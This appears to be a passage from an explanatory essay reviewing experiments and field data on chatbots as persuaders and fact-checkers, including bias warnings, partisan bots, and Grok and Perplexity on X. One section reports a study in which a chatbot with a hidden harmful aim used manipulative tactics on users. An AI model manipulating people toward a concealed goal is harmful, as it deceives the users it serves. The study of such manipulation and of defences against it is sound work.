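The disclosure was also quite different from a warning about bias. It told participants that the AI was meant to persuade them, but the same instructions described it as "neutral and non-judgmental". A person can accept that a doctor wants to talk them out of smoking without thinking the doctor is biased. Costello and colleagues nevertheless describe this condition as removing the AI's apparent neutrality.

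The percentages in the table compare each group with people who had the same kind of conversation without the message.

| Study | What people read before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No AI system is perfectly neutral | 2% (not significant) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Its training data favour the other party | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman | 28% |
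| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade | 46% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI with these instructions to persuade | 50% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to persuade you, but is neutral | 16% (not significant) |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of the warnings, because the experiments also differed in topic, model and participants. Warnings had their largest effects on policy opinions, where a chatbot may have fewer decisive facts to cite than it does about the Moon landing.

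### From these conversations to ordinary fact-checking

The economic beliefs fall somewhere between opinion and fact. Economists can use revenue figures to study whether tax cuts pay for themselves. But whether the government should cut spending in hard times depends partly on what a person wants from government, so disagreeing with economists about it isn't necessarily a misperception. The two statements about trade deficits, that they cost jobs and that they "aren't automatically bad", are also compatible. The researchers relied on GPT-4.1 to identify what economists agree on for each topic. Some participants who resisted persuasion were arguably defending a reasonable view. This matters less for the comparison between warned and unwarned participants, who held similar beliefs, but it affects how much of the lost persuasion counts as lost accuracy.

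Participants also had some reason to suspect the chatbot, because it was instructed to persuade them. It argued against a belief they had just stated, whereas someone who asks Grok whether a photograph is genuine usually wants an answer. A warning about bias might have less effect on people who asked for the answer, or it might have more, because a two-sentence verdict gives them less evidence to judge.

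Participants read the warnings immediately before the conversation and gave their final answer immediately after it. Their resistance could fade with time, as it did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. But the effect could also be stronger on partisans who hear for years that chatbots favour the other side than on participants who read one paragraph in a survey. DiGiuseppe and Robison acknowledge that one short conversation can't show what happens with repeated use.

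### The dilemma of warnings

A warning that protects people from a manipulative chatbot may also make them resist an accurate one. DiGiuseppe and Robison mainly measured this drawback, because their chatbot argued for what economists believe. Orchinik and Rand present a similar loss of influence as protection, because their chatbot pushed people towards whichever side of a political dispute they had not chosen.

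How these effects balance depends on how often the chatbot is right. Take again a chatbot that moves belief by 12 points in whichever direction it argues. A warning removes some share of that persuasion when the chatbot is right, and perhaps a different share when it is wrong. Then

average movement towards the truth = 12 × [accuracy × (1 − share lost when right) − (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share lost when wrong)]

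| Chatbot | No warning | Warning removes 28% of all persuasion | Warning removes 28% when right, 100% when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | +9.6 | +6.9 | +7.8 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | +4.3 |
| Always wrong | −12.0 | −8.6 | 0 |

For the chatbot that is right nine times in ten, a warning that blocked 28% of the true arguments would do net harm even if it also blocked every false one. To do any good, the warning would have to block a share of the false arguments more than nine times as large as the share of true arguments it blocked. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a single falsehood about how to vote could do more damage than several missed corrections about trade deficits.

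No warning is known to help people tell an honest chatbot from a dishonest one. The experiments couldn't test this because they didn't give the same warning to some people facing an honest chatbot and others facing a dishonest one. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics, or between conversations that used facts and those that used emotional appeals. A selective warning might have been expected to leave the fact-based conversations as persuasive as before, although differences between such small groups are hard to detect. Orchinik and Rand call for future work on warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

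The strong party warning may also keep people from being corrected in later conversations, because it made them less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. It also made them slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general. The warning about persuasion did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

Warnings can be more selective if they are attached to what a chatbot is doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw labels in the conversation that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained the aim these might serve. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

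That is a much larger reduction than any general warning achieved, but every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot. The experiment doesn't show how often such labels would appear on honest advice, or how people would react if they did. The tactics the labels are based on include appeals to authority, and a chatbot appeals to authority when it tells someone what most economists think. A poorly designed system could therefore flag the kind of correction that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. Smith and colleagues recognise that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI in general.

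Even when they saw the labels, people seldom asked for evidence. Of their 1,927 messages, 28.4% disputed the chatbot's claims or reasoning, but only 21, about 1%, asked for sources or proof. Links that a suspicious user can check would help most with the dilemma, but none of these experiments tested whether giving warned users such links would restore an accurate chatbot's influence without also restoring a dishonest one's.

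## Experiments that give the chatbot a political identity

The warnings about ChatGPT changed what people thought of it but not its answers. In another study, He and colleagues built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot and had 705 Americans check headlines with them. Participants mostly accepted the verdicts of both. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the finding that a warning reduced a chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

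### A left bot and a right bot

Both bots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Each took its news only from outlets on its own side, as rated by AllSides, which classifies news media by political leaning. He and colleagues also instructed each bot to adopt a left-leaning or right-leaning outlook, so that people could infer its politics from its answers.

Each answer had to open with a verdict ("true", "false" or "unverifiable"), stay under 300 words and cite at least three sources from the bot's own side. Where possible, it also had to cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes. The bots almost always followed these rules.

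The instructions to participants listed typical sources for each bot, without describing either as liberal or conservative. The left bot's sources included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right bot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. In the answers, a blue badge marked a left-leaning source and a red badge a right-leaning one.

In Study 1, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". Half were true, and half favoured one party and half the other. Participants then checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, starting with a randomly chosen bot, and rated each headline again after asking at least one question about it. In Study 2, another 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

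The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, as did 38% of the true ones, so the bots could often find a published verdict. Across the two studies, the left bot correctly labelled 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones. The right bot was slightly less accurate, at 85–91% for false headlines and 80–86% for true ones. The web searches cost about 48 cents per participant, or six cents per headline.

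### Trust followed the verdict, right or wrong

The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts improved discernment through their effects on both true and false headlines, with a slightly larger effect on true ones. The result was much better than ChatGPT 3.5's in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is that these bots confirmed most of the true headlines, while ChatGPT 3.5 had confirmed only 15%. He and colleagues also point out that, unlike in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, their headlines were all recent and people could question a live chatbot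 instead of reading a screenshot.

No comparison group rated the headlines twice without using a bot. This matters less here than in experiments that select people for strong beliefs. A general drift in ratings also couldn't explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after the opposite verdict.

When a bot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. A mistaken "true" raised trust in a false headline by less than a correct verdict would have lowered it. Based on the Study 1 figures, a bot that always answers "true" or "false" must judge 51% of true headlines correctly, but only 37% of false ones, before it does more good than harm. These bots were well above both thresholds.

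An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust whether or not the headline was true, although some of these changes were not statistically significant. People seem to have treated a failed search as a bad sign. Trust rose slightly only for true headlines in Study 2.

### How much the bot's politics mattered

Everyone in Study 1 used both bots, so the simplest test is to compare each person's congruent bot with their incongruent one. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more with the congruent bot. If you pick one change in trust at random from each group, the change with the congruent bot will be the larger one more often than the smaller one, by 11 percentage points. This measure, called Cliff's delta, runs from −1 to 1, and He and colleagues describe 0.11 as negligible.

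They also examined how far away people thought each bot was. Participants placed themselves and the bots on seven-point political scales. A separate group of 356 people had already rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, and the researchers converted those ratings to the same scale. Then

bot distance = |user's position − position the user gives the bot|

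headline distance = |user's position − headline's position|

Both distances can range from 0 to 6. The regression predicted the change in trust from the bot's verdict, the two distances and their product. It also included a separate baseline for each participant, because each person rated eight headlines.

For true headlines in Study 1, the coefficient on bot distance was 0.099 (p < 0.05) and the coefficient on the product was −0.051 (p < 0.01). Therefore

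effect of one extra step of bot distance = 0.099 − 0.051 × headline distance

This formula holds only if the regression used the raw distances. He et al. define the distances as plain differences and mention no rescaling. If they had instead subtracted the average from each headline distance, 0.099 would be the effect for a headline at the average distance, and distant bots would have been more persuasive overall. Their direct comparison of congruent and incongruent bots points slightly the other way, so they probably used raw distances.

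A conservative at 6 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) might place one bot at 6 and the other at 2. For a true headline at 5, which favours Republicans, each step between the person and the bot adds 0.048 to the change in trust. The left-wing bot is four steps away, so it is slightly more convincing, raising trust by about 0.19 more than the right-wing one. For a true headline at 2, which favours Democrats, each step subtracts 0.105, so the left-wing bot raises trust by 0.42 less. That is a substantial loss, since a correct "true" verdict raised trust by 0.93 on average.

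Both signs match the Bayesian account. A conservative expects a left-wing bot to confirm good news for Democrats, so its verdict should carry more weight when it confirms good news for Republicans.

But the rest of the evidence for this pattern is patchy. Among headlines close to the user's politics, trust changed by similar amounts whether the bot seemed close or distant, so the advantage of 0.19 may not be real. Among distant headlines, the only significant difference was between bots seen as distant and those seen as moderately distant. Perceived alignment also had no detectable effect on trust in false headlines, although a Bayesian should discount a politically opposed bot that says "false" about a headline favouring their own side.

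Another problem is that participants gave their opinions of the bots only after hearing all the verdicts, and those opinions were not randomly assigned. A conservative who refuses to believe a headline that favours Democrats may decide afterwards that the bot that confirmed it is left-wing. That would produce the same negative interaction even if the bot's perceived politics had no influence on trust.

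The distances also reflect how strong a person's views are. Someone at the middle of a seven-point scale is at most three points from any other position, so the largest distances all belong to people near the ends, who may be harder to persuade whichever bot they use. The separate baselines only partly correct for this.

One result from Study 2 adds some doubt about the headline variable. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for false headlines that matched the user's politics, but they report a coefficient of 0.157 on headline distance. Under their definition of distance, a positive coefficient means that trust fell less for headlines *further* from the user's politics. That is also plausible, since people have less trust to lose in headlines they already doubt. But the written description and the coefficient's sign can't both be right, and the Study 1 interaction depends on the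 same variable.

### Which bot people chose

When participants could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left one, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. The interaction between bot distance and headline distance was not significant in Study 2, probably because so few people had chosen a bot far from their own politics.

When people can choose a chatbot, many will avoid one they consider hostile. This limits how much perceived alignment can reduce the effect of corrections, but it also means those people won't see its corrections. Conservatives who preferred the right-leaning bot lost a little accuracy, particularly on true headlines, though more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot.

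Correct verdicts worked for both groups, but in Study 2 conservatives ended up trusting true headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest this may be partly because conservatives distrust sites such as Snopes, which both bots had to cite where possible. If so, people may react to the politics of a chatbot's sources as well as to the chatbot's own.

### Naming Grok and Perplexity

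*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) tested Grok and Perplexity, which, unlike the invented bots, have owners and histories. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from the two chatbots moved beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, their response to it depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity.

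Grok and Perplexity are both AI systems that answered questions on X, so a general distrust of machines can't explain why only Grok's fact-checks divided people. The name seems to have mattered because of what people already thought of Grok. In a post about the findings, Rand reported that trust in Grok was also highly polarised, and described the trend as "different political tribes, different AI referees". Republicans are more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks on X, while the reverse is true of Perplexity.

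Naming a chatbot can polarise responses to a fact-check without weakening its average effect. Suppose an unnamed fact-check moves everyone's belief by 10 points. If Grok's name increases this to 12 among Republicans and reduces it to 8 among Democrats, the average is still 10. Researchers who didn't separate the parties would conclude that the name made no difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured only the group whose response the name weakened, so the 28% isn't a good guide to the net effect of a chatbot's reputation on the whole public.

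Polarisation could even do some good where it means a correction comes from a source people trust. A Republican who dismisses PolitiFact might accept it when Grok, against its reputation, rates a Republican politician's claim false. The same trust would make Grok's errors more harmful among Republicans.

Grok's reputation also differs from how Americans rated its answers when its name was hidden, which was as left-leaning. People who react to the name may therefore be reacting mainly to Elon Musk and what they have heard about him. A company can't necessarily change that reaction by making its chatbot's answers more neutral.

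### Fact-checkers with a declared side

*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) used a much more explicit political label, although its experiment did not involve chatbots. In the experiment, 216 Americans saw 12 political headlines as Facebook posts, half of them false. One group saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" on the false posts, after reading that it leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. A second group saw identical warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite description, and a third saw no warnings.

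The table gives the average accuracy ratings of the false headlines, on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The rating of 2.00 is calculated from the published averages.

| Participants | Headline favours | No warning | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Liberals | 3.77 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Liberals | Conservatives | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| Conservatives | Conservatives | 4.71 | 3.19 | 2.87 |
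| Conservatives | Liberals | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Warnings from a politically incongruent fact-checker lowered ratings of false headlines about as much as warnings from a congruent one. The average rating across all false headlines was 3.31 without a warning, 2.34 with a congruent fact-checker's warning and 2.31 with an incongruent one's. Ratings of the true headlines, which never carried a warning, did not change significantly. Discernment therefore rose from about 1.3 points to 2.4 with a congruent fact-checker and 2.2 with an incongruent one.

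The closest comparison with the warning study uses false headlines that favoured the participant's own side, since people wanted to believe those. A congruent fact-checker reduced the headlines' rating by 1.60 points and an incongruent one by 1.43, an 11% smaller effect. The difference wasn't significant, but with roughly 70 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a 28% smaller effect, which would be a difference of only about 0.45 points.

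Lee and colleagues draw attention to the bottom row, where only the Blue Fact-Checker significantly lowered conservatives' belief in false headlines that favoured liberals. They suggest that conservatives found the correction more convincing because they didn't expect it from a liberal source. This fits the theory of biased advice, but the evidence is weak. When liberals and conservatives were combined, the congruent and incongruent fact-checkers did not differ significantly on headlines that favoured the other side. The earlier experiments that Lee and colleagues review also disagree with each other. Berinsky found in 2015 that corrections from unlikely sources were more effective against political rumours, while Swire and colleagues found in 2017 that the source's party made little difference to most people's belief in Donald Trump's false statements.

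The theory also predicts that people will discount a hostile fact-checker when it attacks their own side. Conservatives' ratings fit that prediction, falling by 1.52 points after a Blue warning and 1.84 after a Red one. Liberals' ratings don't fit it, because Red warnings lowered them slightly more than Blue ones did.

Participants understood the labels. Conservatives placed the Blue Fact-Checker at 1.40 on a scale where 1 meant very favourable to Democrats and 7 very favourable to Republicans. But participants had to base this rating on the description they had just read, so it measured comprehension more than real suspicion. The fact-checkers were also fictional, and being told that an unknown organisation leans left may not provoke the same feelings as years of hearing politicians attack a real one.

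### Why did alignment matter less here than after a warning?

These experiments conflict less than they first appear to. For true headlines that favour the other party, the regression by He and colleagues is consistent with a loss of 28% or more. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued against something people believed. The closest equivalent among the two bots is a "false" verdict on a headline, where perceived alignment made no detectable difference.

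The comparison each study made may partly explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a supposedly hostile chatbot with one whose politics most people had no strong opinion about. The other two studies mainly compared a friendly source with a hostile one. If people discount both for being partisan, the two can seem equally effective even though a neutral source would have done better. The study by He and colleagues had no neutral bot, and Lee and colleagues showed nobody the same warnings from a neutral fact-checker. Study 1 provides a hint of such an effect, since trust in politically distant true headlines rose most when people saw the bot as neither politically close nor distant.

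The strength of the cue probably matters as well, because a cue that many people barely notice will have a small average effect even if it strongly affects those who do notice it. People had to infer the two bots' politics from a list of outlets, coloured badges and the wording of the answers. Most got the direction right, but the distances they perceived for congruent and incongruent bots overlapped a good deal, with a Cliff's delta of only 0.29. By contrast, 76–80% of participants in the warning study correctly recalled later whether a message had mentioned a bias and, if so, which one.

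The strength of the cue can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Blue and Red labels were very obvious. What the cue implies about errors may matter more. The warnings said that skewed training data could distort ChatGPT's answers. The label descriptions said only that a fact-checker often called one side's statements false, which would also be true of an accurate fact-checker if that side made more false statements. A Bayesian discounts a source for the errors they expect it to make, which they can't infer from its politics alone.

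The studies also differ in whether people asked for a verdict or heard an argument. The chatbot's politics seemed to matter more when people heard an argument, although the heuristic-systematic model suggests they should matter most for short verdicts. This is probably because participants in the warning study were defending beliefs they had just endorsed, against a chatbot instructed to persuade them. People using the two bots asked the questions themselves, often about headlines they may never have seen, so they had less to defend and nobody to argue with. This explanation is consistent with Little and Nunnari's experiments, in which expecting to argue for a side biased people's reading more than a party endorsement did.

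The subject matter could produce a similar difference without any motivated reasoning. Users can settle whether an event happened by finding a record of it, but judging whether rent control improves housing requires assessing studies. Few people can do that, so most have to rely more on whoever summarises the studies.

The two bots also showed their sources. A liberal who distrusted the right bot could still open its links, and might find a Snopes article among them. In the warning study, GPT-4.1 received only the question, the participant's answer and instructions on how to argue. The links may have partly made up for participants' distrust of a bot from the other side, but both bots supplied them, so the experiment can't show how much the links helped. The rule about fact-checking sites also made the bots more accurate and more alike than rival partisan chatbots might be in practice, so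 a right-wing chatbot that relied entirely on Breitbart would be a harder test.

Reputation seems to best explain the Grok result, since Grok's name alone divided participants without a warning. The invented bots had no reputation, and Perplexity apparently has little political reputation among the public. ChatGPT may also have had little until the warnings gave participants a reason to place it on the other political side.

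The small effect in He and colleagues' study probably reflects how people responded to these particular bots, more than a flaw in how the researchers measured perceptions. They measured perceived distance instead of assigning it, but the most obvious bias this creates would exaggerate the effect of alignment. People who reject a bot's verdict may decide afterwards that it is hostile, and people it convinces may decide that it is fair. Careless answers about the bots' politics could hide a real effect, but the comparison based on the bots' design avoids both problems and also showed very little effect.

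To separate the remaining explanations, an experiment could give everyone the same accurate answers but randomly label the chatbot as sharing their politics, opposing their politics or neutral. Half of the participants would see links, and everyone would ask about a belief they already held and a headline they had never seen. If the opposing label reduced persuasion only for existing beliefs, defensiveness would be the likelier cause. If it reduced persuasion only when the links were missing, people would seem to be discounting a source they could not check.

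## What happens when people ask Grok and Perplexity on X

In most experiments, researchers choose both the claims and the chatbot, but people on X choose both themselves when they tag Grok or a similar bot run by Perplexity. The questions and answers are public, so researchers can collect very large numbers of them and see which posts people question, which bot they ask and what answers they get.

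### Who asks, and why

Renault and colleagues collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests in the February 2026 version of their paper and, according to Wack and Warren, 1,555,275 in the latest version, from September 2026. Most of the requests were about politics, economics or current events. In the February version, fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million.

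The share depends on what counts as fact-checking. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 messages to Grok in many languages from March to May 2025 and used a language model to sort them by purpose. The model classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as requests for information. Someone who asks where a photograph was taken could be doing either, so both 7.6% and 17.8% are approximate.

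People who ask Grok lean Republican, and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, but Renault and colleagues found that supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Republicans may ask about their own party's posts because those posts are more prominent in what they read, or because they doubt some of them.

Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had done in earlier research. This makes it less likely that Grok simply sides with its owner's politics. The finding doesn't show whether either bot makes more mistakes about one party, because that would require separate error rates for each party. The ratings also don't describe Republicans' posts in general, because users chose which posts to have checked.

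Some people who ask Grok whether a claim is true aren't looking for an answer. For *'Grok, is this true?'*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) read 525 messages that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. They judged that only 12.8% sought knowledge. They classed 47.2% as innuendo, such as asking Grok to explain how a politician could still win so many votes after recent revelations. Others asked it to name the biggest liar in Portuguese politics. Paisana and colleagues conclude that people mainly used Grok as a rhetorical device. However, the coders also classed every message whose tone they couldn't determine as innuendo, so that category may include some honest questions.

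Wack and Warren found that only about a quarter of the queries in their sample were insincere, but they had searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", whereas the Portuguese sample included anything addressed to Grok under a politician's post. Coders in both studies had to guess at motives from a few words, which may be the same whether the person is curious or mocking.

Even sincere users often want more than a fact. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety were among the most common topics, and users often asked Grok to settle an argument. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates a voter should choose for competence and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge", a judgment that fact-checkers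 could not rate as true or false.

### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers, and with each other

Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, so two people who doubt the same post may get answers from different systems. Renault and colleagues found that the two bots' ratings agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements.

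When Grok and Perplexity flatly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so their error rates on posts where people asked both add up to at least 13.6%. These posts may be harder than average, because people have more reason to try a second bot when the first answer seems doubtful.

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers for comparison. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version of the paper, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

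These figures replace less favourable ones from the February version, which used 100 posts. On those posts, the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, while Grok's bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. Both bots did significantly worse than the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X, so the change may be due partly to the version tested and partly to the larger sample.

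Matching a fact-checker as often as another fact-checker does sounds impressive, but it is a fairly low standard if the fact-checkers disagree two times in five. A simple model gives an idea of how low. Suppose every post is either true or false, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Then

chance that two raters agree = (chance both are right) + (chance both are wrong)

Two equally accurate fact-checkers who agree 59.3% of the time would each be right about 72% of the time. A bot that agrees with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. The majority verdict of three such fact-checkers would be right about 80% of the time, which is a good reason for newsrooms to have more than one person check a hard claim.

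The model probably overstates everyone's error rate, because real ratings include a middle category. Two people can disagree by choosing "false" and "partly false" without either having the basic facts wrong. The actual error rates are therefore uncertain, but the high disagreement suggests that many of the posts people ask about are hard to label.

The bots also sometimes disagree with Community Notes. Of the posts that notes had marked as misleading, the bots rated between 21% and 28% as true in the first version of the paper, from December 2025, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Wack and Warren's later data give a similar result. Notes were displayed on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. Grok rated about equal numbers true and false, so roughly a fifth of the displayed notes were on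 posts it had rated true.

Not all of these cases are contradictions. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true, 37.4% did not dispute the main claim but raised another problem, such as missing context or an outdated figure. If a post gives a correct crime statistic but misleads readers about the trend, Grok's "true" and the critical note could both be accurate.

### Wars and other breaking news

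Grok's answers have been much less reliable on images from events still unfolding. DFRLab examined the first days of the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days, nearly 130,000 of them about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

An AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport in ruins reached 6.8 million views. The user who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, Grok replied that the video was probably fabricated. Other people kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times.

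Until a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's answers said it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% described the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the footage, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

In a public argument, this inconsistency can help a partisan more than it helps someone who wants the truth. If each answer had an independent 34% chance of accepting the damage as real, a partisan who asked three times would have a 71% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.66³). They could then post a screenshot of that answer and ignore the others.

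The note clearly affected Grok's answers. Grok began citing it within a minute of the earliest screenshot that shows it, and cited it 67 times to reject the video. A few answers still called the footage real.

Reliable news coverage didn't always help. When asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News, CNN and Newsweek and concluded that the footage seemed genuine. The reports of Iranian strikes were accurate, but they didn't establish that this video showed them. Searching for news of an event can easily mislead a chatbot in this way, because the search returns many accurate reports that are consistent with the fake footage.

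Grok did better with some claims. A post seen more than four million times said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. The user who wrote it had posted the story earlier as an April Fools' joke. In more than 170 replies that DFRLab checked, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

Others have found similar mistakes. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Iranian fact-checking outlet factnameh, describes old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza that people shared as Iranian strikes on Israel. Grok told users that it was recent footage from Tehran. In 2026, Full Fact found that Grok 4 mistook a fire near Glasgow's central station for a missile attack on Tel Aviv and accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real. Full Fact used the developer interface, so the bot on X might have answered differently.

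Grok corrected several of these answers after Full Fact published its checks, sometimes citing them. In one case it stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he wasn't the mayor. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to Glauser that AI systems could refer breaking news and other claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. That would suit cases like the airport video, where Grok's answers improved after people had checked the claim.

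### Telling people that a true post is true

The estimate that about half of the posts people question are accurate comes from 47,899 queries, a tenth of those that matched Wack and Warren's search phrases in January and February 2026. They could recover an answer for 24,439 posts. Grok called 40.0% of these posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true.

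That share is fairly robust. It was between 49% and 58% for each of ten subjects, from religion to climate science, and rose only to 53.2% when Wack and Warren excluded queries that seemed insincere. It fell to 46.9% when they counted each query separately, because false posts attracted more queries each. By the time of the analysis, 11.5% of the queried posts had disappeared, and deleted posts may be false more often. But even if three-quarters of them were false, Grok's share of "true" verdicts would fall only to about 48%.

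A "true" verdict can do more for a doubter than a "false" one, because it can move someone who doubts an accurate post toward the right view, while a "false" verdict only makes someone who doubts a false post surer. Experiments also suggest that confirmation works. In DeVerna and colleagues' study of headlines, most of the benefit of human fact-checks came from raising belief in true headlines. Wack and Warren cite a four-country study by Aruguete and colleagues in which people were more willing to engage with corrections framed as confirmations than with those framed as refutations.

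Community Notes doesn't meet this need because X's rules keep it from displaying notes that say a post is not misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. In 2022, X paused ratings of these notes because raters often said that the posts didn't need a note, but it has since resumed them. On the posts that people had asked Grok about, 60.6% of the ratings for these notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X says it plans to make "not misleading" notes eligible for display eventually.

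Confirming more posts carries a risk because a "true" label on a correct but misleading statistic could strengthen the misleading impression. Wack and Warren want researchers to test this before platforms adopt such labels widely. Grok's confirmations may also be wrong, and since only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source, people with doubts often have little to check.

### Has Grok displaced Community Notes?

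People who can get a verdict from Grok in about a minute may see less reason to request or write a Community Note. The two systems may instead do different jobs, since Grok answers quickly whenever someone asks, while a note takes hours but needs the approval of people who usually disagree.

Chatbots and Community Notes rarely cover the same posts. Bobek and colleagues found that volunteers had written any note on only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about. Of the posts on which users wanted something verified, 10.0% had a note, and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful enough for X to display. Wack and Warren's corresponding figures are 15.6% and 3.3%, probably higher partly because they left out replies, which almost never get notes.

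Notes also arrive later. The table gives the median delays that Bobek and colleagues measured.

| Event | Median time after the post appeared |
|---|---|
| Someone asks Grok to verify the post | 6.0 hours |
| First request for a Community Note | 7.5 hours |
| First note written | 10 hours |
| First note that raters found helpful | 21 hours |

Each median covers a different set of posts, since most posts never received a note. But the order was usually the same on individual posts, with someone asking Grok first in 85.7% of cases where a helpful note eventually appeared.

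Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok is an early complement to Community Notes, not a replacement. They also found that the number of times people asked Grok about a post did not predict whether anyone requested a note on it or whether a helpful note appeared.

That finding is weak evidence against displacement, because everyone in the study already had access to Grok. If Grok's arrival had led a tenth of the volunteers to stop writing notes, the number of notes would have fallen on all kinds of posts, including those that nobody asked Grok about. A comparison between posts with many questions to Grok and posts with few could still have found no difference.

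Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared Community Notes activity before and after Grok's launch on X in March 2025. According to Indicator's description of their working paper, they used the three months before the launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after it, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suggest that chatbots may be more of a substitute than a complement, but say that their data don't establish a causal effect.

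The projection depends on three months that were hardly typical, since they began soon after an American presidential election and included a change of president. Anything else that reduced interest in Community Notes that spring would look like an effect of Grok. All four measures fell together, but this does little to rule out other causes, because a general loss of interest would produce the same pattern.

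Community Notes also had other problems. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points to weaknesses in recruiting and keeping authors, and treats Grok's effect as an open question. According to Indicator, X never publishes roughly 90% of the notes that volunteers write, which gives them a reason to quit whether or not a chatbot is available. Later figures are even harder to interpret because, Indicator reports, eight AI bots now write about half of the notes.

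Grok probably displaces some Community Notes activity, particularly requests for notes, since asking Grok is a quicker way to get the same thing. It is less clear why volunteers who enjoy writing notes would stop because other people use a chatbot. The size of any effect is unknown. Grok could also complement Community Notes on most posts, which would never have had a note, while still drawing effort away from the few that would.

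Those few may matter more than their number suggests. Grok's answers about the airport video became more accurate after a note appeared on it. If volunteers write fewer notes because people have turned to Grok, Grok loses one of its better sources in the first hours of a story.

### Who sees the answers, and whether they believe them

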